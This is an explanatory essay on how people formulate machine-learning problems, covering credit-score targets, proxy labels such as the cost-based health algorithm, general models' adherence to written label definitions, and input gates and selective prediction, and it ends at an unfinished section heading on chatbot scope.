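# Human problem formulation in machine learning, and what changes when general models take open requests

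## What problem formulation is and who used to do it

In machine learning, problem formulation is the work of turning a goal into a defined task. Someone chooses what the system should help decide, what counts as a right answer, which inputs and outputs to allow, and how to test the quality of the results. For decades, people did this before any model ran because the methods of the time required it. Companies now sell models that accept requests in ordinary language, so a user can get an answer without anyone having defined a task.

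A lender may want better loan applicants, but no one can train a model on that goal. A computer can fit a formula to past records only if each record includes the answer the formula should learn to predict, and loan files don't record which applicants were "better". Credit scoring, which American lenders have used since the late 1950s, is a good example of how people fill that gap. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) and *Scoring and Modeling*, a March 2007 chapter in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual for bank examiners, both describe the practice in detail.

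### The choices a lender has to make

A lender building a score first chooses which decision it will inform, such as whom to write to, whom to approve, what to charge, or whom to chase for late payment. The FDIC lists separate scores for many of these decisions. Response scores predict who will answer a mailing, revenue scores rank new accounts by the income they will bring in their first twelve months, and attrition scores identify customers about to leave. Each score defines "better applicant" differently, so a person who carries a large balance at a high rate may be an excellent applicant by revenue but a poor one by risk. Suppose the lender chooses approval.

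The next step is to choose the target variable, the measurable quantity that engineers train the model to predict. It is often a proxy for what people care about. For loan approval, the usual target is whether an account goes "bad", which someone has to define. Banks that lend to borrowers with sound credit normally count accounts 90 days or more behind on payment, debts the bank has written off, and some other warning signs. Definitions differ from bank to bank, and a bank's definition for scoring need not match the one it uses in its accounting. Modellers typically watch each borrower for 18 to 24 months, so a borrower who first misses payments in the third year is recorded as good. Every past account then gets a label, the answer treated as correct in training and testing. Applicants whom the lender turned down have no outcome to record, so modellers have to make assumptions about how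 they would have behaved.

The lender then chooses which inputs to allow. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars scoring systems from using race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex or marital status, and restricts the use of age. Lenders voluntarily leave out other facts, such as the record of a consumer having checked their own credit report. The legal limits can change. On April 22, 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule, summarised on its page *12 CFR Part 1002*, removing the regulation's "effects test". Under that test, a neutral-looking practice could count as discriminatory because of its results.

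The output set is all the answers or actions a system can produce. For the classic FICO score, the most common American credit score, it is the whole numbers from 300 to 850. The lender approves applicants who score at or above a cut-off and declines the rest. Managers choose the cut-off by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the cost of the extra bad accounts. A scorecard cannot output an offer of a smaller loan or advice on budgeting, because nobody included those answers in the set.

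A test has to exist before the system goes live. Modellers keep back part of their sample, score it with the finished model, and look at whether good and bad accounts come apart. One common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Write $F_B(s)$ for the percentage of bad accounts that score $s$ or lower, and $F_G(s)$ for the same percentage among good accounts. Then

$$KS = \max_s \, [F_B(s) - F_G(s)]$$

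A value of 0 means the score does not separate the groups at all, and 100 means it separates them perfectly. The calculation uses the labels without checking them, so a lender who defined "bad" carelessly can still get a high value.

Last, the lender decides when a person should step in. Some banks send every applicant whose score falls within a set band to a loan officer for review. Staff can also override the score, though the FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off.

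This work produces a narrow pipeline, meaning a system built for one task, with its own data, labels, model, test and surrounding software.

### Training with and without a defined task

Engineers build almost all such systems by supervised learning, which means fitting a model to examples that already carry the right answer. In credit scoring the examples are past accounts. Each has a set of facts known at the start and a label known at the end, and a statistical procedure, typically logistic regression, looks for the weights that best connect the two:

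$$\log \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + \dots + b_k x_k$$

Each $x$ is 1 if the applicant falls into a certain band, such as owing more than 90 percent of their credit limit, and 0 otherwise. Each $b$ is the weight for that band, which the modeller converts into points. To score a new applicant, the lender adds up the points. The Federal Reserve reports that a typical model uses eight to fifteen characteristics and that, by a traditional rule of thumb, the sample should contain at least 1,500 bad accounts. The weights can't be fitted without labels, which supply the left-hand side of the equation. Larger models have far more weights but depend on labels in the same way.

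Self-supervised training gets its answers from the data themselves. The training program hides a word in a passage, the model predicts it, and the program compares the prediction with the hidden word and adjusts the model's weights. It repeats this over an enormous body of text without anyone having to label anything. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain that the model develops an internal representation of words that can be used for tasks nobody trained it on. The model is still trained on a task, filling in missing words, but that task is the same whether the model will later summarise contracts or mark essays, and no lender or teacher had to define it. Developers then train the model further, for example on human feedback. On Wang and colleagues' account, this mostly customises the existing model and leaves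 its reliance on the general representation in place.

A general model is one trained without a particular task in mind that performs many tasks when someone instructs it in words or images. An open request is an instruction given directly to such a model, without an engineer first defining the task. The lender's analyst can paste in fifty applications, type "which of these are the best?" and get an answer in seconds. That answer depends on some interpretation of "best" and some weighting of the facts in the files, but nobody has chosen a label, held back a sample or set a cut-off. The lender could still make all the old choices and write them into the instructions, or train the general model further on labelled accounts. But it no longer has to, whereas supervised learning could not start until somebody had chosen a target.

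### How one company chose its target

The sequence above is tidier than what happens in companies. Between June and November 2017, a researcher worked as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media firm while studying how its data science team worked. The fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and over 400 pages of notes. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) uses it to follow one project from its first goal to its end. The client was a subsidiary with the pseudonym CarCorp. It collects the details of people who need a car loan and have poor or limited credit histories, and sells those details, known as leads, to car dealers.

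Brian, a project manager at CarCorp, wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. People in the company disagreed about what quality meant. Some looked at the lead's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. The business team could agree only that a good lead brought the dealer business. According to Ron, the business analyst, they narrowed this to the chance that the person would buy, or be able to finance, a car at that dealer. Quality came to mean financeability, but dealers have different approval rules, and one may finance a customer whom another would refuse. The business and data science teams therefore settled on a matching problem, which was to predict the dealer most likely to finance each lead.

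The data scientists ruled that version out because it needed dealers' decisions as labels, and they didn't have them. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told the company whom they had approved, and the rest had little incentive to start. The data scientists told the business team to invest in collecting these labels, and meanwhile both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

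They found credit scores for about a tenth of the leads, and only as approximate ranges, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act kept CarCorp from obtaining exact scores without each person's explicit consent. Adding the ranges had improved the company's predictions of financeability, so the business team asked whether machine learning could fill them in for the other nine-tenths. The credit score was now a proxy for a dealer's decision. But CarCorp's affiliates had divided the scores differently, with a range of 476–525 at one and 451–500 at another, and overlapping ranges cannot serve as labels. While Alex, a data scientist, was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested a simpler approach. Based on market analysis and, to some extent, word of mouth, they believed that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval, so a lead's quality could be defined by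 whether the person's score was above 500.

Alex could not get that to work either. The best models did a little better than a coin flip in the 476–525 range, which straddled the new threshold. Mistakes in that range matter most to a business looking for people slightly above the threshold. Free tax data by postal code did not help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian but decided against it, because Alex could not tell whether the data would be useful without buying them first. The project stopped two months later.

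Business staff proposed nearly every version of the target, and the data scientists mostly found out which versions the data could not support. A federal statute and the indifference of car dealers shaped the outcome about as much as anyone on the project did. Ron attributed the failure to the difficulty of separating people with low scores from people with slightly higher ones, a problem that did not exist when Brian first asked for better leads.

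The versions would also have treated borrowers differently. Matching would have given most people a chance with the dealer most likely to say yes, whereas the threshold would have dropped everyone with a credit score under 500. But matching would also have reproduced whatever biases dealers had shown in the past, so Passi and Barocas do not conclude that it is fairer. The project team did not explicitly debate the ethics of either version.

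This is a single project, chosen because formulation was unusually visible in it, though the researchers report similar dynamics in other projects at the same firm. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process, based on interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and health care, recruited through the researchers' professional networks. The interviewees started from the data they had, tried a target, checked it, and swapped or adjusted it when it failed. Several held to strict cut-offs for predictive performance. One required at least 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. They were often more flexible about whether the target measured the right thing.

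### A recognised step with little method behind it

Practitioners had long recognized this as a separate job. Passi and Barocas trace the idea to "knowledge discovery in databases", a field that grew out of workshops beginning in 1989 and studied the whole process around an algorithm. Its founders wrote in 1996 that a large part of the effort in an application can go into asking the right question. That same year, the carmaker Daimler-Benz, the computer maker NCR and a software firm that became part of SPSS conceived a standard procedure for data mining projects, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, or CRISP-DM. *CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000) set out the procedure in full, and it became the most widely adopted model of its kind.

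CRISP-DM divides a project into six phases: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. In the first phase, the analyst finds out what the client really wants, lists the resources, legal limits and assumptions, restates the business goal as a technical one, and draws up a plan. Chapman and colleagues warn that analysts who don't ask what the client wants may spend their effort on "the right answers to the wrong questions". In their example, the business goal is to increase catalogue sales to existing customers, and the technical goal is to predict how many widgets a customer will buy, given three years of purchases, some demographic facts and the price.

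That translation is reasonable, but the company might have done better to predict who would buy only after receiving a catalogue, or who was about to stop buying. The example gives no rule for choosing, and Passi and Barocas call this conversion from business goal to technical problem underspecified "in the extreme". *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of tools for evaluating AI assistants, repeats an earlier criticism that CRISP-DM assumes a well-defined business goal and data already collected. CarCorp's goal was far from well defined, and it had plenty of data on leads but too little on which ones dealers had approved. The guide does tell readers to expect to move back and forth between phases, as CarCorp's teams did.

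Later methods still give little guidance on choosing a task. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eighteen published approaches to getting from a business problem to a machine-learning specification. Four gave partial guidance on deriving the task, and none gave systematic guidance. A second reviewer independently rated six of the eighteen and agreed completely with the first on this point. The review is narrative and may have missed some methods, but it covers the best-known ones. The older practice was therefore a poor gold standard, because it required people to choose a task but gave them very little help in choosing well.

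### Work that is easy to confuse with it

Feature engineering means constructing useful inputs from raw records. For example, a lender might divide a customer's balance by the credit limit and sort the results into bands. Deciding whether the lender may look at balances at all is part of problem formulation. Model design means choosing a technique, such as logistic regression or a neural network, and its settings. Software can do much of this work. Trabelsi and colleagues describe SmartML, a tool that selects among classification algorithms for a given dataset but cannot determine whether classification was the right task.

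CRISP-DM places these activities in its data preparation and modelling phases, though the boundaries between phases are not strict. Under the guide, analysts set success criteria during business understanding but design the test during modelling. When Alex sorted credit scores into two classes, the work would have looked like data cleaning to an onlooker, but it accompanied a change in what the system was supposed to determine.

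Prompt writing means composing instructions for a general model, and a prompt may or may not contain a problem formulation. "Rank these applicants by their chance of falling 90 days behind within two years, ignore marital status, and refer unclear cases to a loan officer" has a target, a limit on inputs and a fallback. "Find me the best applicants" is also a prompt, but it specifies none of these. Even the first prompt doesn't include a test, so someone would have to build one from past accounts with known outcomes.

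A written definition of the task also gave outsiders something to check. An FDIC examiner can compare the delinquency rate at each level of a credit score and check whether the bank uses the model for its intended purpose, because the bank has defined delinquency and given the score a single use. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that a fixed task gives evaluators a clear target, a bounded set of inputs and results that others can reproduce. Whether losing such definitions matters depends on how much of the reliability of narrow pipelines came from the formulation, rather than from the model or the people around it, and on which kinds of oversight worked only because somebody had written the task down.

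## Choosing what counts as a right answer

A borrower's reliability is a construct, a quality that people care about but cannot observe directly, so lenders use payment records as a proxy for it. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) describes this substitution in a notation that separates what modellers can test from what they can't.

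Write $Y^*$ for the construct, which the dataset does not contain, and $U = \{U_1, \dots, U_m\}$ for the outcomes it does contain, such as the number of days each account was overdue. A proxy target $Y$ is some function of those outcomes, and a model $f$ predicts it from the facts $X$ known at the start:

$$Y = g(U), \qquad \hat{Y} = f(X)$$

For the lender, $g$ is the rule that defines a "bad" account, and the label is the rule's value for one account.

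Modellers can test $f$ on accounts they kept out of training. They can't test $g$ this way, because the data has no column for $Y^*$. If it did, they would train on that column instead. Someone who knows the field has to judge whether $Y$ is a fair stand-in for $Y^*$, which is a question of construct validity. Guo and colleagues call this the relevance of the target, as opposed to the performance of the model. Modellers can partly check $g$ if someone has a better measure of $Y^*$ for a few cases or in a different set of records, but a good result for $f$ gives them no reason to look for one.

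### A health programme that predicted cost

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients likely to need them most. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In October 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a widely used tool using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

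The construct was need for care, and the proxy was a patient's total medical spending over the year. The software predicted this spending from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Spending tracks illness, since sicker people on average receive more care. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons from earlier research, including the barriers that poor patients face even when insured, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination. A model that predicts spending correctly will therefore tend to score a Black patient below an equally sick White patient. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

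Testing the software's accuracy on its own label could not have exposed this. One standard check is calibration by group, which asks whether people with the same score $R$ go on to have the same average outcome whatever their race. For spending, $C$, they roughly did:

$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx E[C \mid R, \text{White}]$$

At the median score, actual costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. The gap appears only when the number of chronic conditions, $H$, replaces spending:

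$$E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > E[H \mid R, \text{White}]$$

An evaluator has to think of $H$ before making the second comparison. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, but it too measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A count of conditions is also a proxy, because it includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, but laboratory measures of diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia showed the same gap.

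Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a score with no racial gap in health by replacing White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This much-quoted figure relies on illnesses already on record, whereas a working model has to predict them. The researchers also trained new models that differed only in their labels. The highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black when the label was total cost, 21.0 percent when it was avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7 percent when it was active chronic conditions.

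The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and kept the rest of the system as it was. By their measure, the change removed 84 percent of the bias.

### When trying out targets is cheap

The cost label came from an industry that had years to think about it. Software can now train and score a model for any proposed target in seconds, which could help people compare more targets before choosing one. Guo and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether it also leads people to choose better targets.

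The participants were 48 science and engineering students who had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning, and 33 of them had applied it to real problems. Each played a data scientist in a university's student affairs office during the COVID-19 pandemic. One task was to find students with mental health problems and offer them therapy, and the other was to find students whose academic performance had dropped and offer them tutoring. For each task, participants built a target from ten yes-or-no survey answers, using either one answer or two joined with "or", which gives 55 possible targets. For the mental health task, the answers ranged from "frequently feel worried about mental health" to "frequently online grocery shopping". The software trained a model for any target a participant tried and reported its sensitivity, the share of students meeting the target that the model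 identified.

A baseline version of the software made no recommendations. Another ranked the 55 targets by relevance, which a language model estimated from how close each target's wording was to the stated goal. A performance version ranked them by sensitivity. The last version listed the Pareto front first, meaning the targets that no other target beat on both measures. Each student used a different version for each of the two tasks, so 24 students used each version.

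Students with the baseline or the performance ranking chose targets that were easier to predict than those chosen with the other two versions, but less relevant by more than one standard deviation. The baseline result is more troubling because nobody had steered those students towards high sensitivity. On average, they began with highly relevant targets and drifted towards ones that scored better, since sensitivity was the only number on the screen. Students with the relevance ranking drifted too, but their choices lost less relevance. Those with the Pareto version made similarly relevant choices after examining fewer different targets, an average of 8.5 compared with 14.8 in the baseline. Students in all four versions described their final choice as moderately relevant and said they had given the two aims similar weight.

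The researchers built the conflict between relevance and performance into the task. They picked survey answers for which the relevant targets were hard to predict, and for the tutoring task they created the conflict by attaching new names to the mental health data. So the experiment measures how people behave when relevance and performance conflict, but does not estimate how often that happens. The language model that ranked targets by relevance also graded the final choices. When Guo and colleagues regraded the choices using the students' own comparisons of targets, the pattern was the same but weaker, and the difference between the baseline and Pareto versions fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.066$).

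Giving up some relevance can also be sensible. Doctors would like to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, twelve hours before it starts, but a reliable warning three hours ahead may help more patients. The students' drift was worse than this kind of trade because they didn't seem to notice how much relevance they had given up.

### Making do with the data at hand

Like the students, the professional data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed felt this pull. The researchers describe this work as bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things out of whatever is available. The data scientists weighed a target's validity against predictive performance, simplicity, the cost of gathering data, and whether the same target would work at another hospital or school.

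One interviewee trying to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease. It proved hard to predict, so the interviewee switched to kidney function, which was easier partly because the measurements already in the model came close to containing the answer. The interviewee accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic. Another interviewee wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of college freshmen and defined it as the gap between their actual grades and the grades their test scores would predict.

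Some of them checked their labels carefully. One worked with veterinarians to define an animal disease, reading clinical notes to find misclassified animals and rewriting the rule 20 to 30 times, until the remaining errors, about 10 percent, seemed tolerable. The head of a team that built an essay-scoring tool printed out student essays and asked former teachers to explain the grades. An education company had scores from a trusted reading test for only a small fraction of its schools, so a data scientist there used pupils' performance on an early lesson instead, and made the partial check on $g$ described above by comparing it with the test scores where they existed.

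Another interviewee abandoned a model for coeliac disease that predicted test results well. The clinic wanted to screen everyone, but doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill. The model's good accuracy did not reveal this mismatch. The interviewee noticed it because of a personal interest in biostatistics and attention to method.

### What takes the label's place in a general model

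A hospital could now give patient summaries to a general model and ask which patients need extra help, without choosing cost, chronic conditions or anything else as the target. The model's working sense of "need" would come partly from the text it learned to complete and partly from the feedback that developers use afterwards. In one common method, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, called a reward model, that gives each answer $a$ a score $r(a)$, so that the chance of a rater preferring $a$ to $b$ is

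$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

and train the general model to produce answers with high scores. Developers also use rubrics, written lists of criteria with which a person or another model grades an answer. A rubric for medical questions might reward an answer for mentioning a dangerous drug interaction and mark it down for false certainty.

Rater preferences and rubric grades both fit the notation of Guo and colleagues, with $Y^*$ as a good answer and $Y$ as the answer that raters picked or the grade assigned using the rubric. Developers can test whether the reward model predicts raters' choices on comparisons left out of its training, but they cannot test in the same way whether raters choose well. A rater may prefer a confident or flattering answer to a correct one, so preferences are a proxy, just as medical spending is.

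A general model's proxy is further from the decision than the health software's was. The software's maker chose spending with care programmes in mind, and a hospital could at least ask whether that suited its patients. Raters for a general model compare answers to thousands of unrelated requests, and they aren't setting a standard for which patients get a nurse. Even if the developer published every comparison and rubric, the hospital would struggle to work out how much weight the model gives diabetes relative to heart failure.

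### How far a written definition controls the answers

The hospital can set its own standard by writing a definition into the prompt, as social scientists do when they use general models to sort texts into categories. A researcher who once paid people to label news reports as "protest" or "not protest" now gives a model the same written definition those people used and collects its labels. Social scientists have closely tested whether models apply the definitions they are given.

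Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, took six disputed concepts, including protest, terrorism, hate speech and fake news, and collected competing definitions from established datasets and studies. Some definitions of protest count labour strikes, for example, and others exclude them. Three models labelled the same texts under each definition, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. For two definitions $d$ and $d'$ and $N$ texts, the researchers measured the share of labels that differed:

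$$\delta(d, d') = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\, y_i(d) \neq y_i(d') \,\right]$$

They also reworded some definitions without changing their rules, to measure the effect of wording alone. Changing the definition altered 2.9 to 61.0 percent of labels on average, depending on the concept and model, while rewording altered 1.4 to 22.2 percent. For every concept and every model, changing the definition had a larger effect than rewording, by a factor of 1.8 to 7.0.

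The 61 percent figure needs some care because it comes from Claude Sonnet 5 judging whether single-sentence claims were fake news, and one of the definitions required facts about the news outlet that the sentences didn't contain. The model mostly gave every text the same label under a given definition, so changing the definition changed the labels of whole batches at once. When the researchers made a small revision, replacing one dataset's 2021 definition of protest with its 2024 version, the share of texts that counted as protests still fell by between 1.7 and 8.5 percentage points.

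A user should want labels to change when the rule changes, since otherwise the definition has no effect on them. Changes caused only by rewording the rule are harder to justify. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging a prompt's clauses without changing its meaning shifted results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, although swapping in synonyms made little difference.

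A model's labels can change with a category's definition and still depend a good deal on what the model already associates with the category's name. To separate these two influences, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, 2026) shuffled definitions among names, so that the definition of a march might appear under the name "rally". A model that applied the written definitions would then label a march as a "rally". They tested Mistral-7B, a small model with downloadable weights, on three collections of political texts.

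| Texts | Categories | Followed the shuffled definition | Kept the original name | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 8 | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| Party platforms | 49 | 3% | 30% | 67% |

Random guessing among eight categories would match the shuffled definition about 12 percent of the time, so the results on the protest reports gave no sign that the model followed the definitions when they conflicted with the names. Training the model further on labelled texts raised its accuracy under the original definitions. In the shuffled test, however, that training mainly made it stick more firmly to the original names, and a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, behaved in much the same way. A researcher who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the models had learned the definitions better. Accuracy checks also failed to reveal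 the bias in the health software, which could predict the recorded answer well while using the wrong rule.

Shuffled names are an unnatural test, and these models are far smaller than the best ones now available. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) also found that how closely models followed definitions varied widely when researchers permuted the definitions. These results are compatible with those of Mamaev and colleagues, who kept each name and changed only where its boundary lay. A definition seems able to change how a model labels borderline cases, but users have less reason to rely on one when they need a familiar word to mean something unusual.

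Labelled examples can help. Models followed the shuffled definitions much more often when Mishra and colleagues added examples labelled by those definitions to the prompt. In *Goldsmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used examples to write the definition itself. Their system starts from a short description and 15 expert-annotated texts. A model proposes revised definitions, and the system keeps a revision only if it reduces errors on those texts. When the task was to mark names of people, organisations and places, the final definition led to correct annotations on 14 of the 15 texts.

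On new texts, the revised definition alone scored 0.728 on F1, which penalises both missed and false answers, and the original description alone scored 0.724. The gap widened to 0.817 against 0.666 when the system also retrieved similar examples and used corrections to its doubtful answers. The original description did worse in that fuller system than alone, so wording can't account for the difference by itself. The model may have needed little definition of categories as familiar as people and places.

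### Were labels a form of oversight?

The manufacturer had trained the health software on one recorded quantity, so Obermeyer and colleagues could identify that quantity, compare it with illness, replace it and measure the improvement. They could also show that the doctors who made the final enrolment decisions had not fixed the problem. Changing the label did far more than asking doctors to review the software's results. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3 percent, while picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9 percent.

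But the label in this case was of little use until someone examined it. The researchers had unusual access to the software's inputs, outputs and training objective, which companies normally keep private. Cost was a common choice across the industry, partly because it was easy to use. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that it is available in many datasets and needs no cleaning. Available data also shaped each version of the target at the car-lead company in the previous section.

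Researchers who label texts by hand have been no more open about their rules. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) set out to repeat political science studies with models in place of human annotators. The original labels were explicit, but most of the studies had not published their codebooks, the written rules that annotators follow. The paper had to reconstruct these rules from the published articles, using GPT-5.5 to draft the definitions.

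Labels made oversight possible, but people made limited use of that opportunity. A definition in a prompt could be easier to inspect than a spending column in an insurance database, since a doctor or patient can read it and object. But reading it doesn't establish which rule the model applied. A hospital that uses a general model could still save the model's rankings and compare them with recorded illness, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. If it found a bias, it could rewrite its definition of need in an afternoon, but it would have to repeat the comparison to find out whether the model had followed the new definition.

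## Restricting what the system is asked

People define the right answer with certain cases in mind, but a working system also receives other cases. Software trained to grade photographs of the retina will give a grade to a photograph of a thumb unless something stops it, because grades are all it can produce. The builders of a narrow pipeline therefore choose a scope, the set of cases and uses they intend the system to handle. They can enforce it with an input gate, which is a rule or model that turns away cases outside the scope or passes them to a person.

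Some gates check the case itself, for example whether a photograph is sharp enough. Others let the system answer only when the model's confidence is high, which researchers call selective prediction. Both kinds of gate reduce coverage, the share of incoming cases that the system answers itself.

### Trading coverage for accuracy

Early work on declining to answer set the threshold using penalties, according to the history in *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019). If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and $d$ for declining, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below $d$. But people often can't put a number on $d$. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) ask readers to imagine choosing $d$ for an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They instead study how many answers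 a system must give up to reach a chosen error rate.

In their notation, $f(x)$ is the model's answer to case $x$, and $g(x)$ is 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it declines. Coverage is the average of $g$:

$$\phi = E[g(x)]$$

The error rate among answered cases, or selective risk, is

$$R = \frac{E[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\phi}$$

where $y$ is the right answer and $\ell$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. On a finite set of cases, $\phi$ is the number answered divided by the number received, and $R$ is the number of wrong answers divided by the number answered.

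A stricter threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers $R$, but only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, a system could decline half its cases and still make mistakes at the same rate on the rest.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their model got about 6.5 percent wrong when it answered everything. They then used labelled photographs to find a threshold that would keep the error rate below a chosen target with 99.9 percent probability. With a target of 5 percent, the model answered 96 percent of new photographs. It answered 85 percent with a target of 2 percent, and 79 percent with a target of 1 percent.

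That guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. A photograph of something outside the ten categories violates this condition, yet the model may still classify it with high confidence. A system with a confidence threshold therefore still needs a defined scope, and someone has to keep its inputs within that scope.

### A worked example

A hypothetical service receives 1,000 cases. Its narrow system is 96 percent accurate on the 800 cases in its scope and 60 percent accurate on the other 200, so it makes 32 + 80 = 112 errors if it handles all of them. A gate can send the out-of-scope cases to people, who are 95 percent accurate. Alternatively, the service could use a general model that is 93 percent accurate on all cases.

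| Arrangement | System answers | System errors | Error rate among its answers | Cases for people | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow system, no gate | 1,000 | 112 | 11.2% | 0 | 112 |
| Narrow system, perfect gate | 800 | 32 | 4.0% | 200 | 42 |
| Narrow system, gate passes 50 outside cases | 850 | 52 | 6.1% | 150 | 59.5 |
| General model, no gate | 1,000 | 70 | 7.0% | 0 | 70 |

The perfect gate cuts the system's error rate by almost two-thirds without improving the model. A vendor could truthfully advertise 96 percent accuracy, but a buyer would also need to know that coverage is 80 percent.

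With the perfect gate, the narrow system and the people together make 28 fewer errors than the general model. The narrow system accounts for 24 of these, because it makes 32 errors on the 800 cases in scope and the general model makes 56. People account for only four, with 10 errors on the 200 outside cases compared with the general model's 14. If each case takes a person ten minutes, the service pays for 33 hours of work to avoid those four errors. It could instead send the outside cases to the general model, for a total of 46 errors and no human work.

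The overall accuracy of 93 percent may also mask lower accuracy on out-of-scope cases. A general model that is 95 percent accurate in scope and 85 percent accurate outside it has the same average, but it makes 30 errors on the out-of-scope cases, and reviewers would prevent 20 of them. Before paying for reviewers, the service would need to know the model's accuracy on those cases separately.

Each outside case that the gate wrongly passes to the narrow system adds 0.35 expected errors, because the system is wrong on 40 percent of these cases and a person on 5 percent. If 80 of the 200 outside cases get through, the gated service is no better than the general model. If the gate wrongly sends 100 in-scope cases to people, total errors rise only from 42 to 43, but the human work grows by half. The table also counts a missed disease and a needless referral equally, and it assumes that everyone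 sent to a person gets seen.

### Photographs the software rejected

Google's eye-screening system in Thailand had a gate that erred in this second direction. The system looked for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness if untreated. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away for grading, which could take up to ten weeks. Google's software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, with more than 90 percent accuracy.

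For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease. Engineers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a quality threshold. Nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. The clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses who saw no sign of disease in a rejected image found this frustrating, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, slow internet connections added to the delays, and each image took 60 to 90 seconds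 to upload.

The quality threshold did have a purpose, since a blur or dark patch can hide the part of the eye that shows disease. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019), a study of an American remote screening programme, notes that about half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease. But specialists don't agree on where to set the threshold. The human readers in that study called between 3 and 27 percent of images ungradable, depending on the reader.

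Changing what happened after the system rejected an image was easier than changing the model. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team amended the research protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's records. The system still rejected images by the same standard, but patients no longer received an automatic referral, which spared some of them a day off work and a worrying trip.

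A system can match specialists at reading retinal photographs and still send them many patients they don't need to see. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a clinical study at nine Thai sites. For retinopathy that threatened sight, the software was 94.7 percent accurate and the specialists who reread the images were 93.5 percent accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. The software detected 91.4 percent of cases and the specialists 84.8 percent. Of the 7,651 patients, 31.5 percent were referred, for reasons including disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (Tran, Estevez and colleagues, 2025), a review of such programmes, adds that the software overestimated how many images were ungradable. The specialists thought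 that only 387 of 602 referred images warranted referral.

### Questions outside a chatbot's scope

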